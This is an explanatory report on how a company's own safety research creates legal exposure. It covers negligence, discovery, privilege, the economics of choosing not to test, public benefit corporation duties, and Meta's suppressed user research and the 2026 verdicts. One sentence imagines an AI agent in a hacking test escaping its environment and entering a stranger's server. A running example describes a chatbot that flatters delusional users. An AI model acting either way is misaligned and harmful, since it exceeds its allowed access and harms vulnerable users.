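# Safety research, legal risk and revenue at AI companies with a public mission

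## How a safety finding becomes a legal liability

AI companies test their models for dangers before release, monitor how people use them afterwards and publish some of what they learn. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have also committed in writing to serve the public as well as their investors. That commitment can conflict with earning revenue. A safety finding is a result of a company's own research, testing or monitoring that shows its product can cause harm. It helps the engineers who might fix the product, but it also helps injured users, regulators and shareholders who want to hold the company responsible. The company's legal exposure is the chance that a finding or its disclosure leads to a lawsuit, a fine, an investigation or a restriction.

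Suppose a company sells a chatbot to several million subscribers. Its researchers compare six months of conversation logs and find that a small group of users is getting worse. These users are prone to delusions and spend hours a day talking to the chatbot, which agrees with them too readily. The researchers have to decide whether to put the finding in a memo or raise it in a meeting, whether to take it to the product team, the lawyers or the board, and whether to publish it. A memo would help the engineers, but it would also record when the company learned of the problem.

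The stakes of such decisions have risen quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, describes how the worst incidents went from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

### Routes from finding to claim

Most US lawsuits over harmful products depend on fault. A company is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care, judged by what it knew or should have known. A claim for failure to warn requires that the seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell the buyer. The chatbot memo would establish that knowledge for both claims. It could also expose the company to punitive damages, awarded beyond compensation to punish conduct such as knowingly ignoring a danger. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in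 punitive damages for a woman with silicone breast implants. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes evidence in the case that Dow Corning had rushed the implants' development, tested them too little and ignored what it knew of their ill effects. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lists similar disputes over the painkiller Vioxx, Guidant's medical devices, Ford cars and tobacco. Plaintiffs have since used Meta's research on its own users in the same way.

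A finding can also contradict what the company has told the public. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices toward consumers, and state laws do much the same. For investors, federal securities Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Silence is safer under this rule, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that an omission doesn't break the ban on half-truths unless it makes some statement misleading. In 2016 Merck agreed to pay $830 million to settle investors' claims that it had misstated the heart risks of Vioxx. The chatbot company would invite such a claim if it had advertised its product as tested and safe for vulnerable people, and kept running the advertisement after its managers read the memo. A company with a public mission tends to talk about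 safety more than its rivals do, which gives plaintiffs more statements to compare with its internal files, although courts usually dismiss vague ones ("we take safety seriously") as puffery.

Sometimes the research itself breaks the law or hurts somebody. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of children, with no general exemption for companies testing whether their image generators will make them. An AI agent being tested for hacking skill might leave the test environment and enter a stranger's server. The server's owner would then have a grievance against the company, and an honest write-up of the test would be a record of the intrusion. Reading customers' conversations to look for harm, as the chatbot researchers did, may also breach a privacy law or the company's own privacy policy.

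In some industries, a company that finds a safety risk must report it by a deadline. Under a Food and Drug Administration rule that Polinsky and Shavell cite, a company investigating a new drug must send the agency a written safety report when tests on laboratory animals suggest a significant risk to people. The agency can then halt the trial. A drug company that runs an extra animal study therefore takes a risk it could avoid by not running the study. Some newer statutes also impose reporting duties on AI developers.

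### Discovery and attorney-client privilege

Plaintiffs rarely know about an internal memo when they sue. They get it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. In federal court, this duty covers any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the burden is proportionate to the case. That includes emails, chat messages, draft slides and raw test data. Lawyers can also question the researchers under oath. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant material. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the contents were damaging to the company.

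Discovery hurts defendants even when they win. Jacob and Shapira's *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* describes physicians' organisations in several countries that lobbied for strict liability, even though it makes doctors easier to sue successfully, because a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The paper's explanation is that a negligence trial examines how the defendant behaved, while a strict-liability trial mostly concerns whether the defendant caused the harm. Doctors feared the depositions as much as the damages, which their insurers paid anyway. An AI company differs from a surgeon in many ways, but its customers, regulators and prospective employees also read what comes out in court.

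Attorney-client privilege, the main exception to discovery, lets a client withhold confidential legal advice and the communications used to seek it. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the lawyers can advise the company, but not the underlying facts. If the chatbot researchers send their memo to the legal department, their request for advice is privileged, but the logs are not, and a plaintiff's lawyer can still ask a researcher what was in them. Copying a lawyer into an email about product design does not make the email legal advice. A related rule protects material that a party prepares for litigation, though a court can order a company to hand over the factual parts if the plaintiff badly needs them and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

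A company might respond by having lawyers commission the study from the start. This can make the study privileged, but privilege lasts only while the communication stays confidential, so the company risks losing it by publishing the study or sharing it freely with product teams. The company also cannot tell a jury that its research proves the product safe and then refuse to show that research. The more it uses the study for safety, the weaker its claim that the study was legal advice.

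Privilege is also lost under the crime-fraud exception when the client sought the advice to further a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer did not know. Privilege covers a manager who asks counsel whether the company has to disclose the memo, but not one who asks for help rewriting it to support a false statement to a regulator. In 1998 a Minnesota court relied on this exception when it ordered tobacco companies to release thousands of documents they had described as legal advice.

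### How far ignorance protects

If written safety findings create legal risk, a company may prefer not to have any. Wagner, a law professor writing about toxic chemicals, argued that US courts reward this choice. A plaintiff with cancer has to show, with scientific research, that the defendant's product more likely than not caused it. The manufacturer is best able to do that research. If it does none, usually nobody does, and the case fails for lack of evidence. She called this "immunity for ignorance". Its counterpart is a "penalty for knowledge". A company that tests its product may give plaintiffs the proof they lacked. Even if the tests find no harm, the company has no dependable protection, because only some courts treat research that matched the state of the art as a complete defence.

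Wagner separated questions that science cannot answer, such as exactly how far results in rats carry over to people, from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Courts put the burden of answering both on the plaintiff. She reported a figure from the 1990s that more than eighty percent of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. She blamed weak markets and weak regulation as well as the courts, so the figure cannot show how much of the gap came from fear of lawsuits. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) went further, arguing that some companies find it cheaper to control the science about a profitable harmful activity than to stop the activity, and that tort law should make them investigate what they have chosen not to know.

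The argument applies only in part to AI. Wagner made exceptions for harms that appear immediately and for rare diseases that point to a single product. Chatbot users or their families often have dated transcripts, which puts them in a better position than a worker trying to establish what was in a factory's air thirty years ago. But a transcript cannot show whether the chatbot worsened an illness that might have worsened anyway. Determining that requires comparing many thousands of users, using data the company holds.

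Ignorance also protects a company less often than the word "immunity" suggests, and the outcome can depend on the court. The negligence standard includes what a company *should* have known, and a stream of user complaints can be enough to show that. Courts have sometimes excused a gap in the plaintiff's proof that the defendant caused. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri case about a chemical plant that had failed to record its toxic releases, the appeals court reasoned that the company's own conduct had made the missing proof impossible. Juries can be harsher. Two-thirds of the verdicts for breast-implant plaintiffs included punitive damages, which Wagner attributed to the manufacturers' disregard of hazards and avoidance of testing. In *Havner v. Merrell Dow*, a 1991 trial over the anti-nausea drug Bendectin, jurors awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages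 on thin evidence that the drug had caused the injury. Interviews afterwards showed that they had spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on anything else. The judge halved the punitive award, and in 1997 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the whole judgment for lack of scientific proof of causation.

Deliberately avoiding a finding also carries legal risk. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, some areas of US law treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. An email telling the chatbot researchers to drop their study "because of what it might show" would be more damaging evidence against the company than most studies.

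Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in the use of released products, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and invented facts. The paper attributes this to the risk that such research could hurt a product's sales or bring regulation. But the universities' figure was 6%, and universities have no product to defend, so something else must account for much of the neglect, perhaps the lack of access to usage data that the paper also describes. The count also leaves out the safety documents that companies issue with their models, and it cannot detect studies that companies ran but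 did not publish.

### The economics of not looking

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) gives the basic economic analysis of these incentives. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle 2014) sets out the standard model and extends it. In this model, a company spends x on care. An accident then has probability q(x), which falls as x rises, and does damage d, so the total expected cost is x + q(x)d. The company does not know whether its activity is dangerous (d is large) or safe (d is small). If it stays uninformed, it has to choose one level of care for the average case, which is too little for a dangerous activity and too much for a safe one. Information is worth the money the company saves by matching its care to the danger.

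Under strict liability, a company pays for all the damage it does, so it saves as much from information as society does and will pay for a study whenever the study is worth its cost. Under negligence, companies have a reason to investigate if courts treat failure to investigate as a fault in itself. If courts look only at the precautions a company took, its incentive to investigate may not match the benefit to society. Louis Kaplow and Shavell, in another paper of that year, thought that negligence could push companies to gather too much information, since a company that learns what care the law requires can meet that standard and escape liability.

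Wagner objected that this reasoning assumes victims can prove their case without the company's research. An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A safety test costs $2 million, and the product has a 20% chance of having a defect. The defect would cost $30 million to fix and do $100 million of harm if left in place. A company that tests, and fixes what it finds, expects to spend $2 million plus 20% of $30 million, or $8 million. A company that does not test causes an expected $20 million of harm, but pays only if victims can prove their case. If the chance of that is p, the company's expected cost of not testing is $20 million times p.

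| Chance p that victims can prove their case | Company's expected cost if it does not test | Expected cost if it tests and fixes | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2m | $8m | Not testing |
| 24% | $4.8m | $8m | Not testing |
| 40% | $8m | $8m | No difference |
| 60% | $12m | $8m | Testing |
| 100% | $20m | $8m | Testing |

Below 40%, the company gains by not testing, even though testing would make society $12 million better off. The bottom row, where victims always succeed, is Shavell's result for strict liability.

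The example assumes that a company that finds the defect will repair it, and legal discovery gives it good reason to. Suppose the chance of proof rises to 90% once the test result is in the company's files. Leaving the defect in place would then cost an expected $90 million, before any punitive damages, while the repair would cost $30 million. A company that orders the $2 million test therefore also takes on a 20% chance of a $30 million repair. For the chatbot company, most of that $30 million might be lost revenue, since a chatbot that flatters its heaviest users less may keep fewer of them.

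Legal rules can change p. Suppose that victims have a 60% chance of proving that the defect hurt them and, separately, a 40% chance of proving that the company knew or should have known about it. They must prove both, so p is 60% times 40%, or 24%, and the company does not test. If a court or legislature now presumes that a seller knows the defects of its own product, victims no longer have to prove knowledge. Then p rises to 60%, not testing costs $12 million, and the company tests. But if victims had only a 30% chance of proving that the defect hurt them, the presumption would raise p to at most 30%, and the company would still save money by not testing.

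For that reason, Wagner aimed her reform at causation. If a manufacturer could not show a minimum of safety research, courts would presume that its product caused a plaintiff's serious injury, provided that the product might have caused it and the plaintiff's exposure was normal. A manufacturer that had completed comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune from suit. Courts already make a smaller presumption in warning cases. According to *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, most courts presume that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, and without that presumption sellers would have too little incentive to warn. Punitive damages instead increase what a company pays if it loses. If a victim of an untested product could expect to collect twice the harm, the company would gain from ignorance only while p was below 20%.

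Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to test its systems for safety. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may decline information about its risk even when the information is free, because an uninformed company can buy cover priced for the average risk, while a test could move its premium up or down. Large corporations are probably less risk-averse than the individuals in this model. But Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents is currently covered by general policies that do not mention it and charge nothing for it, so businesses with such policies save nothing on their premiums by learning that their systems are safe. Insurers have begun to write exclusions, which would shift the cost back to the policyholder.

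A company that has tested its product must still decide whether to disclose the results. A law could require disclosure, but that has its own drawback. Polinsky and Shavell compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure in a model where companies can pay to learn how much harm their product does. When disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and withhold bad ones. Silence makes buyers suspicious, but only somewhat, because a silent company may never have tested its product.

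In an example with invented figures, a company earns $50 million if it can show that its product is safe and $10 million if buyers learn that it is dangerous, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If companies must disclose their test results, buyers know that a silent company has not tested, and it earns $28 million. Testing brings an average of $30 million, so the company will pay at most $2 million for a test. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers are more suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns only $24 million. But the company can now withhold a bad result, so testing brings either $50 million or $24 million. That averages $37 million, so it will pay up to $13 million for a test. Voluntary disclosure therefore leads to more research but lets companies hide bad results.

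Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, including when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because buyers are fully compensated for any harm and so don't need to know the risk in advance. This assumes that victims always win in court and that money can make them whole, which are strong assumptions when the harm is a suicide. Polinsky and Shavell also concede that compulsory disclosure would be better if a regulator could dictate the research, because companies could no longer avoid disclosure by not investigating. US regulators require specific tests for bicycle brakes and the fire resistance of mattresses. To do the same for AI systems, they would need to know which tests to require, and that knowledge is mostly inside the companies.

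### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary corporation may spend money on safety if they can connect it to the stockholders' long-run interest. PBC directors have a wider duty, because the statute quoted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit written into its certificate of incorporation. A user whose delusions the chatbot deepens is clearly among the people affected, so a PBC board that learns of the memo has to take that user into account.

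The statute does not say how much weight the user should get. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that studied the memo, ordered a repair and kept the finding private to avoid lawsuits would very probably pass. So would a board that published the finding and accepted the loss of sales. A PBC board has more legal room than an ordinary board to publish, but very little pressure to do so.

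Only stockholders can challenge the choice by suing to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Users, employees and the researchers who wrote the memo have no such right, and under the statute directors owe members of the public no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. A stockholder with 2% of a private AI company has little reason to demand a publication that would lower the value of the stake. Once the company is listed, a foundation or an activist fund could afford a $2 million stake. Even then, a suit is unlikely to cost the directors money, because most Delaware companies shield directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. A failure to balance does not by itself count as either unless the company's certificate of incorporation says so.

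The periodic report looks more promising. At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and factual information based on those standards. The board picks the standards, so it could hardly leave out the memo's result if it had chosen to track severe psychological harm among users, but the memo would be irrelevant if it had chosen to count free subscriptions for schools. The default rule does not require the company to release the statement to anyone other than stockholders.

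Directors of every Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and this duty may do more than the PBC statute to discourage ignorance. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By the same reasoning, the board of a company that sells chatbots would be unwise to arrange never to hear about harm to users. The duty requires a system for informing the board, but it does not require the board to inform anyone else. A PBC can go further by using its certificate or bylaws to require that the statement mandated by the PBC statute be public, appear more often, or use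 an outside body's standard.

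## Meta's research on its users and the court cases that used it

### The tobacco precedent

Decades before social media, cigarette makers let lawyers manage their safety research. The companies founded a research council in 1954 and promised the public independent studies of smoking and health. From the mid-1960s, industry lawyers ran a separate set of "special projects" within it, choosing scientists whose results or testimony were likely to help in court and before Congress. The lawyers also monitored the companies' own laboratories. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, showed that rats would repeatedly press a lever for doses of nicotine, a sign that the drug was addictive. Outside lawyers warned that such work could hurt the industry in lawsuits. Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and closed the laboratory in 1984.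 Another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, planned to send its British parent's scientific reports through a lawyer so that it could claim attorney-client privilege over them.

The US Justice Department sued cigarette manufacturers in 1999 under a racketeering statute aimed at organised crime. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for some fifty years about disease, addiction and their marketing to young people. She wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" by telling scientists what to study and what to leave alone, vetting papers, destroying documents and making baseless claims of privilege. The companies paid no damages because an appeals court had ruled that the statute did not let the government recover their past profits. Kessler instead ordered them to publish corrective statements, which first appeared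 in newspapers in 2017.

Kessler found that the tobacco companies committed fraud by publicly denying that smoking caused disease and addiction. Steering research helped them keep up the denial, but she did not treat it as a fraud in itself. Plaintiffs suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have similarly tried to connect what its researchers found with what the company told its users.

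### What Meta's researchers found

Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago to analyse how its services affected people. Vanian (2026) reports in the CNBC article *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that the company did this partly to show that it took the risks of its inventions seriously. No law required the research. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. Because Meta is an ordinary corporation, its directors did not have the duty of a public benefit corporation's board to balance profit against the interests of users.

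The public first saw much of this research in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving the company. According to one slide from 2019, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another, 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts and 6% of American teenagers with such thoughts traced them to Instagram. Haugen also took the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee that October.

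Meta answered that the body-image figure covered only girls who already had the problem, and that some of the research drew on as few as 40 teenagers. It added that on eleven of the twelve issues in one survey, girls who were struggling reported more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The surveys were also limited because they asked teenagers what they believed Instagram did to them, and people can be wrong about that in either direction. Measuring the actual effect takes an experiment in which some people stop using Instagram.

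Meta began Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life, according to a court brief described in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people deactivated Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), which cites the same brief. School districts suing Meta and other platforms had obtained the underlying documents in discovery.

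Meta did not publish the result. The plaintiffs allege in their brief that Meta called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared staying silent to tobacco companies not disclosing what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress when it said it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

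Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports. Fast Company quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointing to "expectation effects". Participants in such a study know that they have left Facebook. If they have read that it makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and then say that they do.

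That is a real problem, and random assignment does not remove it. But a larger experiment suggests that Mercury's result was in the right direction. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied about 20,000 Facebook users before the 2020 US election. They paid one group to stay off Facebook for six weeks and a control group to stay off for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. These participants also knew which group they were in, so expectation could explain some of that small gain.

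Meta cooperated in the election experiment, so it did not entirely refuse to study the question. Still, a flaw in a one-week study is a reason to run a better one, but it does not explain why the company kept the result from the public for five years. Meta could have published the numbers with Stone's objection.

### Lawyers and research after the leak

In September 2025 a group of current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's research on children in virtual reality. They claimed that after Haugen's disclosures the company's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of young people's safety in its headsets. The *Washington Post* reported that guidance from late 2021 suggested researchers could make sensitive work less risky by involving lawyers, so that privilege would cover it, or by writing up findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

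One of the group, the researcher Jason Sattizahn, described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said that his boss then ordered the recording and the notes destroyed. Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said that privacy law can require a company to delete data about young children, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its headset division on youth safety and other social issues. The number of approvals does little to answer the main complaint, which was that lawyers changed what researchers could ask and report in the approved studies.

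By then, a judge was examining similar advice in a consumer-protection suit that the District of Columbia had brought in 2023. Meta had handed over four documents in discovery and then reclaimed them as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them in private, and her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) required Meta to produce them. The documents were messages from November 2022 to July 2023 in which researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. In two, the lawyers advised removing material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third was about efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation on harmful content that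 the researchers had planned to give to executives.

The District also argued that Meta had waived privilege when its head of global affairs denied, in an October 2021 interview, that the company buried research whose implications it disliked. Williams rejected this because the executive had not disclosed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in court. She relied instead on the crime-fraud exception to privilege. This required only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. Federal litigation over teenagers' mental health was already under way when the lawyers gave the advice, and she reasoned that they were helping Meta obscure its liability. She expressly left open whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied, in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research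 showing teen harm, judge rules*, that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes the courts' reasons. The federal court accepted sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. It found that Meta had not irreversibly altered any evidence, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice survived. The state court held that privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could still tell jurors what the research found and that Meta had not published it.

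The District's Court of Appeals declined to intervene that July. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), it found no "clear and indisputable error" in Williams's ruling. That test is so demanding that the refusal does not mean the court agreed with her. The District has since settled with Meta, so its suit is unlikely to establish whether the advice furthered a fraud.

Under the California state court's rule, lawyers may advise other companies to drop a study before it starts, and a plaintiff may never learn why the study did not happen. The protection against destroying evidence does not help, because a study cancelled that early leaves no data to destroy. Williams's approach would make such advice riskier to give, but her reasoning depended partly on when the advice was given, and companies make many decisions about research before any lawsuit.

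### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries ruled on Meta's conduct within two days. In New Mexico, jurors found that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), they decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. They imposed $375 million in civil penalties, which Technology Magazine's *Meta’s US$375m Verdict Signals Shift in Platform Safety* describes as the maximum under state law. That maximum is $5,000 per violation, so the total corresponds to 75,000 violations.

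The next day a state jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta's back-to-back courtroom losses*). TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

The plaintiffs in both trials drew on millions of internal documents. According to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, jurors saw executives' emails, presentations and staff studies. The studies included surveys in which many teenage Instagram users reported unwanted sexual advances, and the halted research that linked less use of Facebook to less depression and anxiety. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta, had told the Senate in 2023 about one such survey,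 in which about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. Meta's lawyers argued that the research was outdated and that the plaintiffs had taken it out of context.

This evidence served different purposes in the two cases. New Mexico accused Meta of deception, so the state could ask jurors to compare a survey result with a public statement about safety. The Los Angeles plaintiff alleged negligence, which requires only that a company should have known of a danger. Punitive damages in California also require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company's own studies are an obvious place to look for it. Neither verdict shows how much weight jurors gave to any particular study.

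In June 2026, the Los Angeles judge refused to order a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*), and both companies appealed (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen expected them to rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post (Harvard Gazette, *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*). Carter doubted that either March verdict would survive on appeal (2026, *Social Media’s Courtroom Losses May Not Last*).

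The New Mexico case went to a second phase before a judge. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and introduce safeguards for young users in the state, including warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal.

State attorneys general opened a third trial that month in federal court in Oakland. Their claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). About $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Suits by individuals and school districts continue.

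The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal communications, and lets the auditor take concerns directly to the states, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). However, Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The agreement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

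The largest penalty so far came in a separate New Mexico case over what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. A jury found 43.9 million wilful violations, which came to $219 billion at $5,000 each. In October a judge reduced this to $25 billion, plus 15% annual interest until Meta pays, according to Hendricks's *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026). *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Meta expects to win on appeal.

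### Internal figures and Meta's reports to the EU

US law did not require Meta to publish its research on teenagers. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer, requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors, and to publish reports on those risks and what they are doing about them.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared these reports from Meta and TikTok with internal documents from the US lawsuits. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their private data, according to its press release, *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*. Very few minors, often less than 2%, used safety tools such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not switch on the optional reminders.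 In 2023 Meta also found that an Instagram account-suggestion feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly two million minors over three months. About 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request.

A parent who reads that Instagram offers break reminders would judge them differently knowing that almost no teenager turns them on. But the lawsuits brought out documents that the plaintiffs wanted, which may make Meta look worse than a typical sample would. The Act also lets companies leave confidential information out of the published reports while giving regulators the full versions. The differences between the published reports and the court documents are therefore firm evidence of what the public could read, but weaker evidence of what Meta told the European Commission.

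### Whether liability discourages research

Vanian's article raised the concern that the verdicts would discourage AI companies from studying the harm their products do. Zuckerberg had made the same argument in an October 2021 note to employees about Haugen's leak. He wrote that attacking companies that study their effects on the world sends the message that it is safer not to look.

The evidence that Meta cut back dates from well before the verdicts. *Meta敗訴雖引發研究責任討論,仍擴大100億美元AI資料中心投資*, in the Chinese-language newsletter techsoda1, reports that after Haugen's disclosures Meta shrank several teams that studied harm. In September 2022 the company disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. Fear of another leak may explain some of this, but so may cost, since Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March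 2023. Fear of leaks or lawsuits is a weaker explanation for the end of Project Mercury, which Meta stopped before both Haugen's leak and the wave of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

The research also continued. In 2023, Meta found that Instagram had recommended groomers to minors, and messages in the District of Columbia case show that its researchers were studying teenagers' mental health in the same period, while lawyers told them what to remove. Meta's documented response to legal exposure was mainly to supervise research more closely rather than end it. Outsiders may find closer supervision harder to notice than an end to the research.

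The usual reply to Vanian's worry is that the juries punished Meta for ignoring its research and contradicting it in public. The New Mexico verdict supports this most clearly, because the jury's findings included concealment. A lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) expected companies to respond by reassessing safety and making sure they understood their platforms.

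If Meta had never hired social scientists, New Mexico would have struggled to prove that the company hid what it knew, and the Los Angeles jurors would have had less reason to award punitive damages. The plaintiffs could still have used user complaints and outside studies to argue that Meta should have known. Meta would probably still have lost, but with smaller verdicts.

If Meta had kept the researchers, acted on their findings and told parents about them, most of the deception case would have had no basis. But acting on the findings would have reduced revenue, because Meta sells advertising and earns more when people stay longer. The changes might have been similar to the settlement's default limit of two hours a day for teenagers.

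The reply is therefore right about what the New Mexico jury punished, but it does not fully answer the worry. The verdicts make research legally safer only for companies that are willing to act on it. As in the example of the $2 million safety test, a company that gets a bad result must either pay for an expensive repair or face a larger liability, so a company that expects to refuse the repair is legally better off without the study.

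The verdicts are too recent to show how AI companies will respond. Kate Blocker, research director of the nonprofit Children and Screens, told CNBC that those companies mostly study how their models behave and have done much less research on how chatbots affect children's development. That gap existed before the juries ruled. Research on how a product affects its users is also the kind that hurt Meta most in court.

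## Google, DeepMind and the review of research before publication

Meta's lawyers intervened in research about the company's users. Google's disputes with its scientists have mostly concerned AI technology itself, and they began years before families started suing chatbot makers. A company may hold back a finding because it could help a plaintiff or a regulator, because rivals could use it, or because it makes the company's products look bad. A law that reduced liability for disclosed findings would weaken only the first of these motives.

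Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary shareholder-owned corporation, like Meta. Its main AI lab, DeepMind, tried for years to leave that structure.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders agreed to sell on the condition that Google set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use. DeepMind later declined to say who sat on the board.

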